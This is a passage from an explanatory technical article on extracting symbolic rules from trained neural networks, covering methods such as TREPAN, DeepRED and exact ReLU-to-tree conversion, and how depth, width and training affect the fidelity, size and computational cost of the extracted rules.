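# How a neural network's architecture and training affect the rules that can be extracted from it

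## What rule extraction is and how its success is measured

Rule extraction is the translation of a trained neural network into a symbolic description of what the network does, such as a list of if-then rules, a decision tree, an automaton or a short program. A neural network stores what it learns as numbers, many billions of them in the largest networks, and reading them reveals almost nothing about which inputs produce which outputs. An extracted description should reproduce the network's behaviour in a form that people can check. The first method dates from 1988. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, reviewed 89 papers on feedforward neural networks, the simplest kind, and found that most of the methods suit networks with few layers.

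In *Rule Extraction in Trained Feedforward Deep Neural Networks*, Negro and Pons (2024) leave for future work the question of whether a network's architecture and training affect how well it can be translated into rules. They propose to vary architectures and training techniques and observe the effect on the extracted rules, to learn about "the relationship between network structure and explainability". Their own experiments could not answer the question because they tested only one network design per task. They applied their extraction method, COLOSSUS, to one network that classifies wines and one that classifies breast tumours, each with two hidden layers of the same type of unit.

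"Explainability" here covers both extractability and readability, and one can be high while the other is low. Extractability is how faithfully a given method can describe the network in a description of a given size. Readability is how easily a person can follow that description.

### Networks and their parts

A feedforward network passes numbers in one direction through layers of simple units. The first layer holds the input, for instance thirteen chemical measurements of a wine. Every unit in a later layer multiplies each number that reaches it by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and puts the total through an activation function f:

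output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

If f is a threshold function, the unit fires (outputs 1) when the total is above zero and otherwise outputs 0. A ReLU outputs zero for a negative total and leaves a positive one unchanged. The tanh function maps any total to a value between -1 and 1. The last layer gives the network's answer, and the layers between input and output are called hidden layers. A network's depth is its number of layers, and its width is the number of units in a layer. The designer fixes the architecture before training, which starts from arbitrary weights and changes them a little at a time so that the network's answers on a set of examples move closer to the correct ones.

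A single unit is usually easy to describe, but hidden layers are harder to interpret. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, points out that a network often spreads one meaningful feature over many hidden units, while each unit helps represent several features. An exact description of one unit may therefore not match any concept a chemist or doctor would recognise.

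### Decompositional and pedagogical methods

A decompositional method describes the hidden units or layers and then combines the descriptions. *xDNN(ASP)* (Trieu and Son, 2026) demonstrates this on a small network trained to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network has hidden layers of four and two tanh units. The program first runs the training examples through the network and records every unit's output. A decision-tree learner then looks for a rule that predicts the training label from the last hidden layer, and finds that one of the two units is enough. The answer is 0 when that unit's output is at most -0.372, and 1 when it is higher. Next, the learner looks for rules that use the four units in the layer below to predict when the output is at most -0.372. Finally, it expresses the conditions on those units in terms of the inputs. The result is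 a chain of rules from input to answer. DeepRED, an earlier method for deep networks, is also decompositional.

The architecture affects every step of this procedure. Each additional hidden layer adds a round of rule-finding, and each additional unit adds candidate conditions. The type of unit also matters. Many decompositional methods treat a hidden unit as a switch that is either on or off, but Craven objects that hidden units in trained networks often use the values in between. In the XOR network, the cut separates the training examples perfectly, but the unit does not behave like a switch, since the outputs nearest to the cut on either side are -0.372 and -0.231 on a scale from -1 to 1.

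A pedagogical method uses only the network's inputs and outputs. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presents the standard example, TREPAN, which grows a decision tree by querying the network. An ordinary tree learner has less data to work with at deeper nodes, because each split divides the training examples into smaller groups. TREPAN avoids this by generating new inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the path to the current node and using the network to label them. In the published experiments, it considered at least 1,000 labelled inputs before choosing any split. It always expands the node that offers the largest estimated improvement to the tree, calculated as the share of inputs that reach the node multiplied by the share of those on which the tree and network disagree.

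The splits in a TREPAN tree are M-of-N rules, which hold when at least M of their N conditions are true. For example, "2 of {a, not b, c}" means the same as "(a and not b) or (a and c) or (not b and c)". The longer version is in disjunctive normal form (DNF), an "or" of "and" clauses. Any M-of-N rule can be written in DNF, though the result is often much longer.

*Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* (Al Iqbal, 2011) questions the point of the pedagogical approach. Since the method ends by training a tree anyway, the tree could be trained on the original data, without a network that is itself sometimes wrong. But on all four of Craven and Shavlik's tasks, the TREPAN trees were more accurate than trees grown directly from the data, significantly so on three. On the heart-disease task, TREPAN's accuracy was 81.8%, compared with 71.0% for the common tree learner C4.5.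 Someone who wants to know what a particular network does also needs a tree extracted from that network, because a tree grown from the original data describes the data instead.

*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) describes another pedagogical method, which evolves rule sets with a genetic algorithm. A population of 100 rule sets goes through 200 generations of recombination and mutation, and the rule sets that most often give the same output as the network survive.

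Two networks of different depth may compute the same function. A pedagogical method given the same queries returns the same rules for both, so depth, width and type of unit can affect its result only by changing the function the network computes. A decompositional method may return quite different rules for the two, because it builds its description from the networks' parts, which differ.

### Fidelity, accuracy and size

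Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the extracted rules give the same output as the network. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the network or the rules give the correct answer. Size has no single definition. Researchers count rules, conditions or the nodes of a tree, and take a small count as a sign of readability.

*From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026), which extracts rules from a simple type of network for graph data, argues for fidelity as the central measure because the network's own mistakes do not affect it. Any disagreement between the rules and the network therefore comes from the extraction, through either the vocabulary of the rules or the limit on their size. This is right for a single network. When the same extraction method and size limit are applied to several networks, differences in fidelity also reflect differences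 between the networks.

Craven and Shavlik's results show the measures side by side. They used networks with at most one hidden layer and limited each tree to 15 internal nodes. The last column gives the number of conditions in each tree.

| Task | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Tree fidelity | Conditions in tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 20.8 |
| Promoters (a type of DNA sequence) | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 23.8 |
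| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 36.0 |
| Congressional voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.8 |

In the promoter row, the tree is right more often than it agrees with the network. The task has two classes, so whenever the tree and the network disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the row's figures give the share of each case. The network was right and the tree wrong on a little under 9% of the test sequences, and the tree was right and the network wrong on a little under 6%. The cases where only the tree was right raise its accuracy, but they are still errors in the tree as a description of the network.

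Negro and Pons score their rules only against the correct answers. On wine, their network was 92% accurate and the rules 97%; on breast tumours, the network was 99% accurate and the rules 95%. If both wine percentages refer to the same samples, the rules and the network must disagree on at least 5% of them, and the rules' higher accuracy then counts against their fidelity. Most of what makes the wine rules accurate also comes directly from the data rather than through the network. The rules test whether four measurements fall within certain ranges. The analysis of the network's weights picked out one of the four, the amino acid proline, and a calculation on the data supplied the other three. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest value in the data for a given class.

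Fidelity also depends on which inputs are used to measure it. Kodavanti and colleagues trained networks on the middle 80% of a breast-cancer data set and kept back the cases with extreme values. The networks made no errors on test cases from the middle range, so the evolved rules' 94.7% accuracy on those cases is also their fidelity. On the extreme cases, the networks were right 75.9% of the time and the rules 90.9%, so the two disagreed on at least 15% of cases. The paper presents this as a success because the rules generalise better than the networks, and it is one for anyone who wants a better classifier. But a hospital that kept using the network and relied on the rules to learn how it treats unusual patients would get wrong information in at least one in seven such cases.

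Rules can have high fidelity but poor accuracy. On the diabetes data in the same paper, networks trained on the middle 90% were right on 72.6% of ordinary cases. Rules that copied those networks perfectly would be wrong on more than a quarter of those cases, however clear the rules were. A short rule doesn't necessarily have high fidelity. The fidelity of "always answer no" is the share of inputs for which the network answers no. At the other extreme of size, a table that lists every possible input with the network's output has 100% fidelity but is useless to a reader.

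### One unit, two rules

A unit with three inputs, each 0 or 1, is small enough to follow completely. Suppose that it fires when

1.0x₁ + 0.9x₂ + 1.1x₃ > 1.5

No single input can reach the threshold of 1.5, since the largest weight is 1.1, but any two can, since the two smallest weights add up to 1.9. The unit therefore computes exactly "2 of {x₁, x₂, x₃}", and the small differences between its weights don't affect its output. Now suppose training on other data had produced the weights 2.0, 0.5 and 1.2, with the threshold still at 1.5.

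| x₁, x₂, x₃ | Total with first weights | Fires? | Total with second weights | Fires? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | no | 0 | no |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1.0 | no | 2.0 | **yes** |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.9 | no | 0.5 | no |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1.1 | no | 1.2 | no |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1.9 | yes | 2.5 | yes |
| 1, 0, 1 | 2.1 | yes | 3.2 | yes |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2.0 | yes | 1.7 | yes |
| 1, 1, 1 | 3.0 | yes | 3.7 | yes |

The first input is now enough to activate the unit on its own, and the other two are enough together, so the exact rule is "x₁, or x₂ and x₃". The old rule fails on one of the eight input combinations, where only x₁ is on, so its fidelity to the retrained unit is 87.5%. The number of inputs, the activation function and the threshold are unchanged, so the difference between the rules comes from training alone.

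The old rule's fidelity is 87.5% if all eight inputs are equally common. It would drop to 50% if the input with only x₁ on made up half the cases the unit receives in use, and rise to 100% if that input never occurred.

The comparison of size also depends on the form in which the rules are written. In DNF, "2 of 3" needs three clauses with six conditions in all, while the rule for the retrained unit needs only three conditions, half as many. If M-of-N rules are allowed, "2 of 3" also needs only three conditions, and the retrained unit's advantage disappears.

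### Whether a short description exists, and whether a method finds it

Craven notes that any network with discrete inputs and outputs can be described exactly by a finite set of rules, because the number of possible inputs is finite. A short set may not exist, and whether it does depends on the rule language as well as the network. For example, a unit that fires when at least 10 of its 20 inputs are on can be described by one M-of-N rule, but describing it in DNF takes 184,756 clauses, one for each way of choosing 10 inputs from 20.

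Even when a short description exists, it still has to be found. With n binary inputs there are 3ⁿ possible "and" clauses, since each input can be true, false, or absent in a clause. For 20 inputs that is about 3.5 billion. A method that works on one unit at a time can use the signs of the weights to reduce this number. An input with a positive weight can only help the unit to fire, so no clause for firing needs to require that it be off. This leaves two possibilities per input, or about a million clauses for 20 inputs. Some early search methods reduced the search further by capping the number of conditions in a clause, but they then couldn't find valid rules with more conditions than the cap, even if the full rule set was short.

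The breast-cancer experiment in *NeuroRule* shows how far the two problems can diverge. When evolution rewarded only agreement with the network, the best rule sets for the networks trained on the middle 80% of the data had 38.6 conditions on average. Kodavanti and colleagues then repeated the runs with a second reward for having fewer conditions. The average fell to 1.5, and accuracy on test cases from the middle range was again 94.7%. The networks' design and training had not changed. Someone who saw only the first runs might well have concluded that networks of this kind need about forty conditions to describe.

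## Exact conversion of ReLU networks and the cost of depth and width

A mechanical procedure can convert the weights of any ReLU network into rules that describe the network exactly. The rules have 100% fidelity on every possible input, including inputs unlike the training data. The drawback is the number of rules, which depends on how many units the network has, how they are arranged in layers, and how many inputs the network takes.

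### From on-off patterns to rules

A ReLU unit is on when its weighted total is above zero. Otherwise it is off and adds nothing to the next layer. For any given on-off pattern, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, so its output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Inputs that share a pattern therefore lie in the same linear region, a set of inputs on which the network computes one linear function.

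Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020), in *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, turned this into an algorithm called EC-DT, which builds a decision tree that tests one unit at a time. The root tests whether the first unit of the first layer is on, both branches then test the second unit, and so on through the layer. For the next layer, the algorithm takes each branch separately, sets to zero the weights leading out of the units that are off on that branch, and multiplies the remaining weights together. This gives a new test on the original inputs, which can differ from branch to branch even for the same unit. Each leaf becomes one rule, whose conditions are the inequalities on the path and whose conclusion is the linear function for that pattern of on and off units.

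Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a network that computes XOR. Two hidden units without biases are enough for this:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), output = h₁ + h₂

Two units have four on-off patterns. Both units can be on only if x₁ > x₂ and x₂ > x₁, which is a contradiction, so the algorithm deletes that pattern. The other three patterns give rules that compute XOR when the inputs are 0 or 1: if x₁ > x₂, the output is x₁ − x₂; if x₂ > x₁, the output is x₂ − x₁; and if they are equal, the output is 0.

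The conditions in such a tree test weighted sums, which makes them harder to read than those of an ordinary tree. An ordinary tree might test whether one measurement of a wine is above a threshold, while a condition in the converted tree can involve all thirteen measurements, each with its own weight.

*Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) derives the same equivalence and extends it to other designs, including convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. Before any cleaning, a ReLU network with m hidden units becomes a tree with 2ᵐ leaves. If the activation function has k straight pieces instead of two, the tree has kᵐ leaves. A smooth function such as tanh would need infinitely many branches for a single unit, so a finite tree can only approximate a tanh network, by replacing the curve with straight pieces.

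Aytekin trained a small network to compute y = x² from 5,000 examples with x between -2.5 and 2.5. It had four hidden units in two layers, so the full tree had 16 leaves. Many of its tests were redundant. For example, a branch on which x is already below -1.16 doesn't need to test whether x is below 0.32. Removing such tests left five rules:

| If x is | the network outputs |
|---|---|
| below -1.16 | -3.67x - 3.22 |
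| from -1.16 to 0.11 | -1.00x - 0.12 |
| from 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37x - 0.50 |
| from 0.32 to 1 | 0.55x + 0.09 |
| above 1 | 3.47x - 2.83 |

This is a best case for rule extraction, because the table describes the whole network and makes its faults easy to find. The network's pieces are not symmetrical around zero, although the true function is. The last rule also continues in a straight line indefinitely, so at x = 5 the network outputs about 14.5 instead of 25.

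Larger networks rarely allow this. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, give a faster conversion algorithm, with proofs that cover biases, convolutional networks and recurrent networks. They warn that the trees may be too complex to understand and that image tasks may still be too large for the method. They therefore use the tree to calculate how much each input contributed to the output, which is useful but does not produce a set of rules.

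### The cost of width

Aytekin notes that if the first layer has 64 units, the tree has at least 2⁶⁴ branches, or about 18 billion billion. Most of these branches may contain contradictory conditions, though, and in a network with one hidden layer, the number of inputs determines how many can be free of contradictions.

Each unit in the first layer switches at a boundary where its total is zero. With one input, the boundary is a point on a line, and n points cut a line into at most n + 1 pieces. With two inputs, the boundaries are straight lines in a plane. A new line crosses each of the earlier n − 1 lines at most once, so they divide it into at most n stretches, and each stretch cuts one existing region in two. The same argument works in any number of dimensions. If R(n, d) is the largest possible number of regions for n units and d inputs, then

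R(n, d) = R(n − 1, d) + R(n − 1, d − 1)

and the solution is

R(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of n. Ten units give at most 11 regions with one input, 56 with two, and 1,024 with ten or more. For 64 units and two inputs, the maximum is 2,081. Only when there are at least 64 inputs can all 2⁶⁴ patterns occur, but this is a low bar for images, where every pixel is an input.

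Training has little effect on this number. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, point out that boundaries in general position, such as those placed at random, always produce the maximum. Two networks with one hidden layer of the same width will therefore nearly always have the same number of patterns, even if one has learned a simple task and the other a difficult one.

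### The cost of depth

Additional layers can raise the number of pieces much faster than additional width. The standard demonstration uses one input between 0 and 1 and two units that compute

T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5)

T(x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 as x goes from 0.5 to 1. This folds the interval in half and stretches it back to its original length. The inputs 0.3 and 0.7 both become 0.6, so later layers produce the same output for both. Whatever the next layer does to the interval therefore appears twice in the final function, the second time as a mirror image.

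A second layer of the same kind folds the folded interval again, which gives four straight pieces. Five layers give 2⁵ = 32 pieces. They use ten units, which could make at most 11 pieces in a single layer. With 40 units, a single layer can make up to 41 pieces, while twenty folding layers make 1,048,576.

The network is much shorter than its list of rules because it reuses the same few weights. Jaakkola and Lee, in *Locally Constant Networks*, obtain a similar result for a type of network derived from ReLU networks, in which M units are enough to represent a tree of weighted-sum tests with 2ᴹ leaves. The tree's branches share parameters inside the network, but exact conversion writes each branch out separately.

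### Typical networks have far fewer patterns

The folding network works only if its weights fit together precisely, so that the slope doubles at every layer, reaching 32 after the fifth, and every fold falls in the right place. Hanin and Rolnick asked how many patterns networks have when nobody has chosen the weights for this purpose.

Their main theorem concerns the average number of patterns in a network with random weights. For N units and d inputs, with N at least as large as d, the average number per unit of volume in a sufficiently large cube of input space is at most

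(T·N)ᵈ / d!

where T is a constant. Depth does not appear in the formula. The reasoning is simplest for one input. A new piece begins wherever some unit switches on or off, so a large number of pieces requires units that switch many times as the input increases. A unit's total would have to swing back and forth across zero, which takes either very steep slopes or slopes that are closely coordinated with the biases. Random weights are unlikely to produce either.

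The theorem makes four assumptions. The weights must come from a continuous distribution, and so must the biases, even when all the other parameters are known. The slopes of the units' totals must stay bounded on average, and the biases must not cluster too tightly around particular values. The theorem also excludes networks that reuse weights, such as convolutional networks, although Hanin and Rolnick expect a similar result there. Depth still matters, because T depends on the bound on the slopes. For a standard random start with layers of equal width, that bound depends on the ratio of depth to width, so a very deep and narrow network could still have many more patterns.

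The slopes and biases are not guaranteed to remain well behaved during training, so Hanin and Rolnick counted patterns as networks learned MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. They did this on flat two-dimensional slices through the space of possible images. Networks of several depths and widths started with about N²/2 patterns per slice, roughly the number for a single layer of N units. Over twenty passes through the data, the number fell slightly and then recovered.

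They then tried tasks on which having many patterns should help. They gave some of the digits random labels, which a network can only memorise, and trained networks with three layers of 32 units to memorise random labels for points in a plane. These three-layer networks are predicted to have 96²/2, or 4,608, patterns in the plane. Memorisation increased the number of patterns, but at most by a small factor. Changing the learning rate or the size of the initial weights made little difference.

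This is good evidence that, for a fixed number of units, depth has little effect on the number of patterns in small networks trained in the usual way. But even with only two inputs, a 96-unit network typically has 4,608 exact rules, too many for anyone to read. The MNIST images have 784 inputs, far more than the 96 units, and in that case the theorem's limit is 2ᴺ, the number of conceivable patterns. The counts on slices are weak evidence of how many of these patterns occur in the full space.

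### How hard it is to explain a single decision

Explaining one decision requires only the rule for that input, not the whole list. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) describes how to find it. Running the network on the input shows which units are on, which gives one inequality per unit. Many of these inequalities are redundant, and solving one linear program (a standard optimisation problem that computers handle well) per unit identifies those. The work grows in proportion to the number of units, whereas finding every region can take 2ⁿ steps for n units.

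But a rule obtained this way covers only one region and may need dozens of conditions. A person would usually prefer a short reason that covers many inputs. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) studied how hard it is to compute such reasons. They compared three kinds of classifier with inputs of 0 and 1: perceptrons, free binary decision diagrams and multilayer ReLU networks. A perceptron is a single unit with a threshold. A free binary decision diagram is like a decision tree, except that branches may rejoin and no path tests the same input twice.

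A "2 of 3" unit illustrates the questions they considered. Suppose its first two inputs are on and the third is off.

- *Minimum change* asks how few inputs have to change before the answer changes. Here one is enough, since turning off the first input stops the unit from firing.
- *Minimum sufficient reason* asks for the smallest set of inputs whose values alone guarantee the answer. Here it is the first two inputs, because the unit fires whatever the third one is.
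- *Count completions* fixes some of the inputs and asks how many settings of the rest give a "yes". If only the first input is fixed as on, the answer is three out of four.

They also considered the easier task of checking whether a proposed reason is sufficient.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
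| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Check a sufficient reason | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Count completions | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial time" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm solves every case of the problems in the table's other classes, and that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones. A perceptron's answer is easy to explain because an algorithm can rank the inputs by how strongly they support it and select them in that order. A multilayer network can simulate any logical circuit, so questions about it are as hard as questions about circuits in general.

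No question in this table is easier for multilayer networks than for decision trees or single units, which agrees with the usual opinion that multilayer networks are less interpretable. Whether trees or single units are easier depends on the question. The minimum sufficient reason problem is NP-complete even for a plain decision tree, so extracting a tree from a network doesn't make every later question easy to answer.

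Depth is harder to analyse because all the hardness results for multilayer networks already hold for a small, fixed number of layers, so the standard complexity classes cannot separate shallow networks from deep ones. Barceló and colleagues therefore used parameterised complexity, which measures how a problem's difficulty depends on one part of it that is assumed to be small. Here that part is k, the number of inputs that may change in the minimum-change question. Parameterised complexity has a hierarchy of difficulty classes related to the depth of logical circuits. Barceló and colleagues proved that, for every t ≥ 1, the minimum-change question is in a lower class for networks with 3t + 3 layers than for networks with 9t + 27. With t = 1, the question is strictly easier for networks with 6 layers than for networks with 36.

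The proof requires that the rungs are distinct, which is widely assumed but unproven, and that the weights have few digits. It doesn't separate networks with 6 layers from those with 7, or even 20. Like every result in the table, it is about the worst network in each class, which training may never produce.

Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether a network with one hidden layer has more than one linear region, but that the same problem is NP-hard for networks with two hidden layers. In the worst case, adding a second hidden layer therefore makes it infeasible to determine whether a single linear rule describes the entire network. Counting the regions exactly is #P-hard even with one hidden layer.

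Other recent papers mostly confirm that multilayer networks are hard to explain, and they rule out some ways around the problem. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) studies how much of the input can change while the answer stays the same, the opposite of minimum change, and again finds perceptrons and decision diagrams easier than multilayer networks. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that finding a reason that is nearly as short as possible is also hard. For one common kind of reason, in which fixed reference values replace the missing inputs, it is NP-hard to guarantee a reason within a factor of about n of the shortest, where n is the number of inputs. That is nearly the weakest guarantee possible, since a list of all n inputs is at most n times as long as the shortest reason.

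*Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) describes a shift in the field towards reasons that only have to hold with a certain probability, but cites proofs that the shortest such reason is still hard to find for neural networks. The difficulty also depends on the form of the extracted description. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) reports a stark contrast between decision trees and rule lists or sets, even though the lists and sets look simpler.

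### Many regions can share one label

An exact list of regions can be far longer than a faithful description needs to be, partly because different activation patterns may give the same linear function. Stargalla and colleagues give an example with two inputs, x and y, and six hidden units in two layers. Only seven of the 64 conceivable patterns occur, and they produce three linear functions. The network reduces to "if x is at most 0 and y is above 0, output 0; if x is above 0 and y is larger than x, output -x; otherwise output -y". They also found six definitions of a linear region in the literature, and for this network the count ranges from three to seven depending on the definition.

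Classification shortens the description further, because only the label matters. Suppose a network has one input and ten hidden units, which output ReLU(x − 1), ReLU(x − 2) and so on up to ReLU(x − 10). The network adds these up and outputs "yes" if the total is above zero. It computes a different linear function in each of its 11 linear regions, but the single rule "yes if x is above 1" reproduces all its answers.

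The folding network also has ten hidden units, but no such shortcut exists for it. If it answers "yes" when its final output is above 0.5, the answer switches 32 times as the input goes from 0 to 1, so an exact list has to name 16 separate "yes" intervals, each covering 1/32 of the range. A list of at most four intervals can agree with the network on no more than 62.5% of inputs, compared with 50% for always answering "no". In a richer language, "fold five times, then compare with 0.5" is a short and exact description. The folding network is harder to describe with intervals than the other network because its label changes more often.

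Nguyen and colleagues provide some evidence on where trained networks fall between these extremes. All their networks for the standard data sets had two hidden layers of five ReLU units, so there could be at most 1,024 patterns. They tested EC-DT and two approximate methods, C5 and Extended C-Net. C5 is an ordinary tree learner that tests one input at a time. Extended C-Net uses C5 to find rules about the last hidden layer, then uses the weights to translate these into weighted sums of the inputs. They pruned all the trees and averaged the figures over 100 trained networks per task.

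| Task | Exact rules (EC-DT) | Extended C-Net rules | Fidelity | C5 rules | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged banknotes | 45.7 | 3.9 | 99.8% | 12.1 | 98.9% |
| Wine | 27.4 | 3.0 | 98.2% | 4.5 | 94.5% |
| Skin colour | 28.9 | 7.7 | 92.6% | 48.3 | 91.9% |
| Robot following a wall | 12.2 | 18.9 | 98.4% | 9.9 | 97.8% |

On the banknote task, about four rules worked nearly as well as 46, so most of the boundaries between regions in those networks evidently had little effect on the decision. In the skin-colour networks, C5 produced more rules than the exact tree and still had lower fidelity, probably because it can approximate a slanted boundary only with many small steps. On the robot task, Extended C-Net produced more rules than the exact tree.

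These methods do not always find short approximations with high fidelity. On HIGGS, a large particle physics data set, Extended C-Net reached 86.8% fidelity and C5 reached 84.9%. Fidelity varied by more than ten percentage points between tasks, even though the networks all had the same two layers of five units.

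## DeepRED and the retraining of deep networks before extraction

Exact conversion lists every on-off pattern that can occur, including those that don't affect the answer. In *DeepRED* (2016), Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen gave up exactness and described only the units and thresholds that matter on the training examples. They knew of no earlier extraction algorithm that anyone had tested on a network with several hidden layers.

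### From one layer to the next

DeepRED extends CRED, Sato and Tsukimoto's 2001 method for networks with one hidden layer. Like the program that Trieu and Son applied to their XOR network, DeepRED works backwards from the output, growing a new tree for each condition until the trees test the network's inputs. It grows the trees with C4.5 and handles one class at a time. A unit that no tree uses never appears in the rules, and a condition that appears in several rules needs only one tree.

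DeepRED then removes the hidden units from this chain of rules by substitution. Zilke and colleagues illustrate this with a network that chooses class 1 when hidden unit 2 is above 0.5 and hidden unit 1 is at most 0.6. The tree for the first condition has three paths that lead to "yes", so the condition becomes three clauses in DNF. If the tree for the second condition has two such paths, each of the three clauses combines with each of the two, and the single rule becomes six.

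After each substitution, DeepRED deletes clauses that contradict themselves, for instance by requiring an input to be both below 0.1 and above 0.2. It also deletes redundant conditions, such as "above 0.4" in a clause that already requires "above 0.5".

### How substitution multiplies clauses

Suppose the rules for the last hidden layer consist of two clauses with two conditions each, and every condition, at every layer, expands into two clauses of two conditions. Expanding a clause with t conditions then produces 2ᵗ new clauses with 2t conditions each, because each condition can be replaced by either of its two clauses.

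| Substitutions | Clauses | Conditions per clause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 × 2² = 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 × 2⁴ = 128 | 8 |
| 3 | 128 × 2⁸ = 32,768 | 16 |

A fourth substitution would give more than two billion clauses. These counts are before simplification, which may leave a short rule set if many clauses contradict themselves or repeat each other, but the computer has to store the long version first.

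Zilke and colleagues tested DeepRED on five networks, with different settings for the tree learner and different amounts of data. They gave each run 24 hours and 10,000 megabytes of memory, and 65 of the 141 runs (46%) exceeded one of these limits. Most of the failures happened during substitution, when the first two layers had produced many rules.

Three of the networks had the same hidden layers, with ten units and then five. One had 784 inputs and distinguished the handwritten digit 1 from other digits; DeepRED finished only 4 of 21 runs on it. The other two had five inputs each and learned artificial tasks that differed in a single clause. In both tasks, the answer was "yes" if x₁ = x₂, or if x₁ > x₂ and x₃ > 0.4. The first task had a further clause that compared inputs with one another (x₃ > x₄, x₄ > x₅ and x₂ > 0), while the second had the simpler clause x₅ > 0.8. DeepRED finished 11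 of 36 runs on the first task and 23 of 36 on the second, although the two networks had identical architectures.

How DeepRED compared with a pedagogical method also depended on the task. Zilke and colleagues used C4.5 as a baseline, growing a tree directly from the network's inputs and outputs. On the first task, DeepRED's best rules beat the baseline, mainly because they were much shorter. On the second, the baseline's rules were shorter and more faithful. A tree that tests one input at a time can represent x₅ > 0.8 with one split, but needs many splits to approximate x₃ > x₄.

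Removing inputs before extraction helped DeepRED. The procedure, taken from an earlier method called RxREN, drops inputs one at a time as long as the network's accuracy stays within a chosen margin of the original. With a 5% margin, the rules became shorter in every comparison, with no clear overall loss of fidelity. On the digit network, DeepRED never finished without this step, but a 10% margin removed too many inputs and fidelity fell sharply.

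### Parity in a hand-built network and in trained ones

The fifth network computed the parity of eight inputs (whether an odd number of them are on). Zilke and colleagues set its weights by hand. González (2017), in *Reconstruction of Boolean Functions from Deep Neural Networks*, notes that no unit has more than two incoming and two outgoing connections. The network combines the inputs in pairs, then keeps combining the results in pairs until one remains.

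The rule for parity grows under substitution as in the table above. For two inputs it is "(a and not b) or (not a and b)", which has two clauses of two conditions. For four inputs, a and b each stand for the parity of a pair, and both "a" and "not a" expand into two clauses of two conditions. Repeating the substitution for eight inputs gives 128 clauses of eight conditions, or 1,024 conditions in total. Changing any one input changes the answer, so every clause has to mention all eight inputs and simplification can't shorten the rule.

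DeepRED found these 128 clauses from training data that contained 150 of the 256 possible inputs, about 59%, and the extracted rules also agreed with the network on the rest. With half of that data, it still produced reasonable rules. The baseline tree never did better than chance.

The pairwise structure lets DeepRED learn from so little data because every tree has to learn a function of only two values. With four inputs, the examples 0011, 1101, 1000 and 0110 are enough to determine the answer for all 16 input combinations. The first two digits of these examples include all four combinations, and so do the last two, so DeepRED can learn how each pair behaves. The parities of the two pairs also include all four combinations, which is enough to learn the final step.

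González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz (2017), in *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*, tried to repeat this with trained networks. They kept the layer sizes, connected every unit to all the units in the next layer and trained the weights by backpropagation. DeepRED no longer recovered the logic, even when the network had trained on all 256 inputs. When DeepRED used only some of those inputs for extraction, most of the logic ended up in the rules between the input units and the first hidden layer, and each of those rule sets depended on most of the input units. On the remaining inputs, the final rules were right at most half the time, and more data made them worse.

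More data can make a tree learner worse at predicting unseen cases, as XOR of two inputs shows. If the learner has seen that 00 gives 0, while 01 and 10 both give 1, its tree will predict 1 for the missing case 11, whichever input it tests first. The correct answer is 0. In parity problems such as XOR, the cases most similar to an unseen one differ from it in a single bit, so they all have the opposite label. The more of them the learner has seen, the more likely it is to predict the wrong label.

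González and colleagues describe these experiments as preliminary and give no figures, but the comparison is informative. If a trained network classifies all 256 inputs correctly, it computes the same function as the hand-built one, so the difference in DeepRED's results must come from how the networks compute it. It is less certain that the number of connections causes the difference, because a person also chose the hand-built network's weights to represent parities of pairs.

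### Removing connections and polarising units

González and colleagues took the hint that networks with few connections are easier to describe and tried to turn ordinary trained networks into such networks. The idea goes back to Rudy Setiono, who in the 1990s removed connections from networks with one hidden layer before extracting rules from them. Let wⱼₖ be the weight from input k to hidden unit j, and vₚⱼ the weight from that hidden unit to output p. Setiono's method trains the network with a penalty on large weights and then removes

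- the connection from hidden unit j to output p if |vₚⱼ| ≤ η
- the connection from input k to hidden unit j if |vₚⱼ · wⱼₖ| ≤ η for every output p

where η is a small threshold. The second test looks at the whole path from input to output. A weight of 2.0 into a hidden unit can go if the only weight leading out of that unit is 0.01, since the product is just 0.02. When no connection passes either test, the method removes the connection into a hidden unit whose largest product is smallest. It then retrains the network and repeats the process until the error becomes too large, at which point it restores the last acceptable version.

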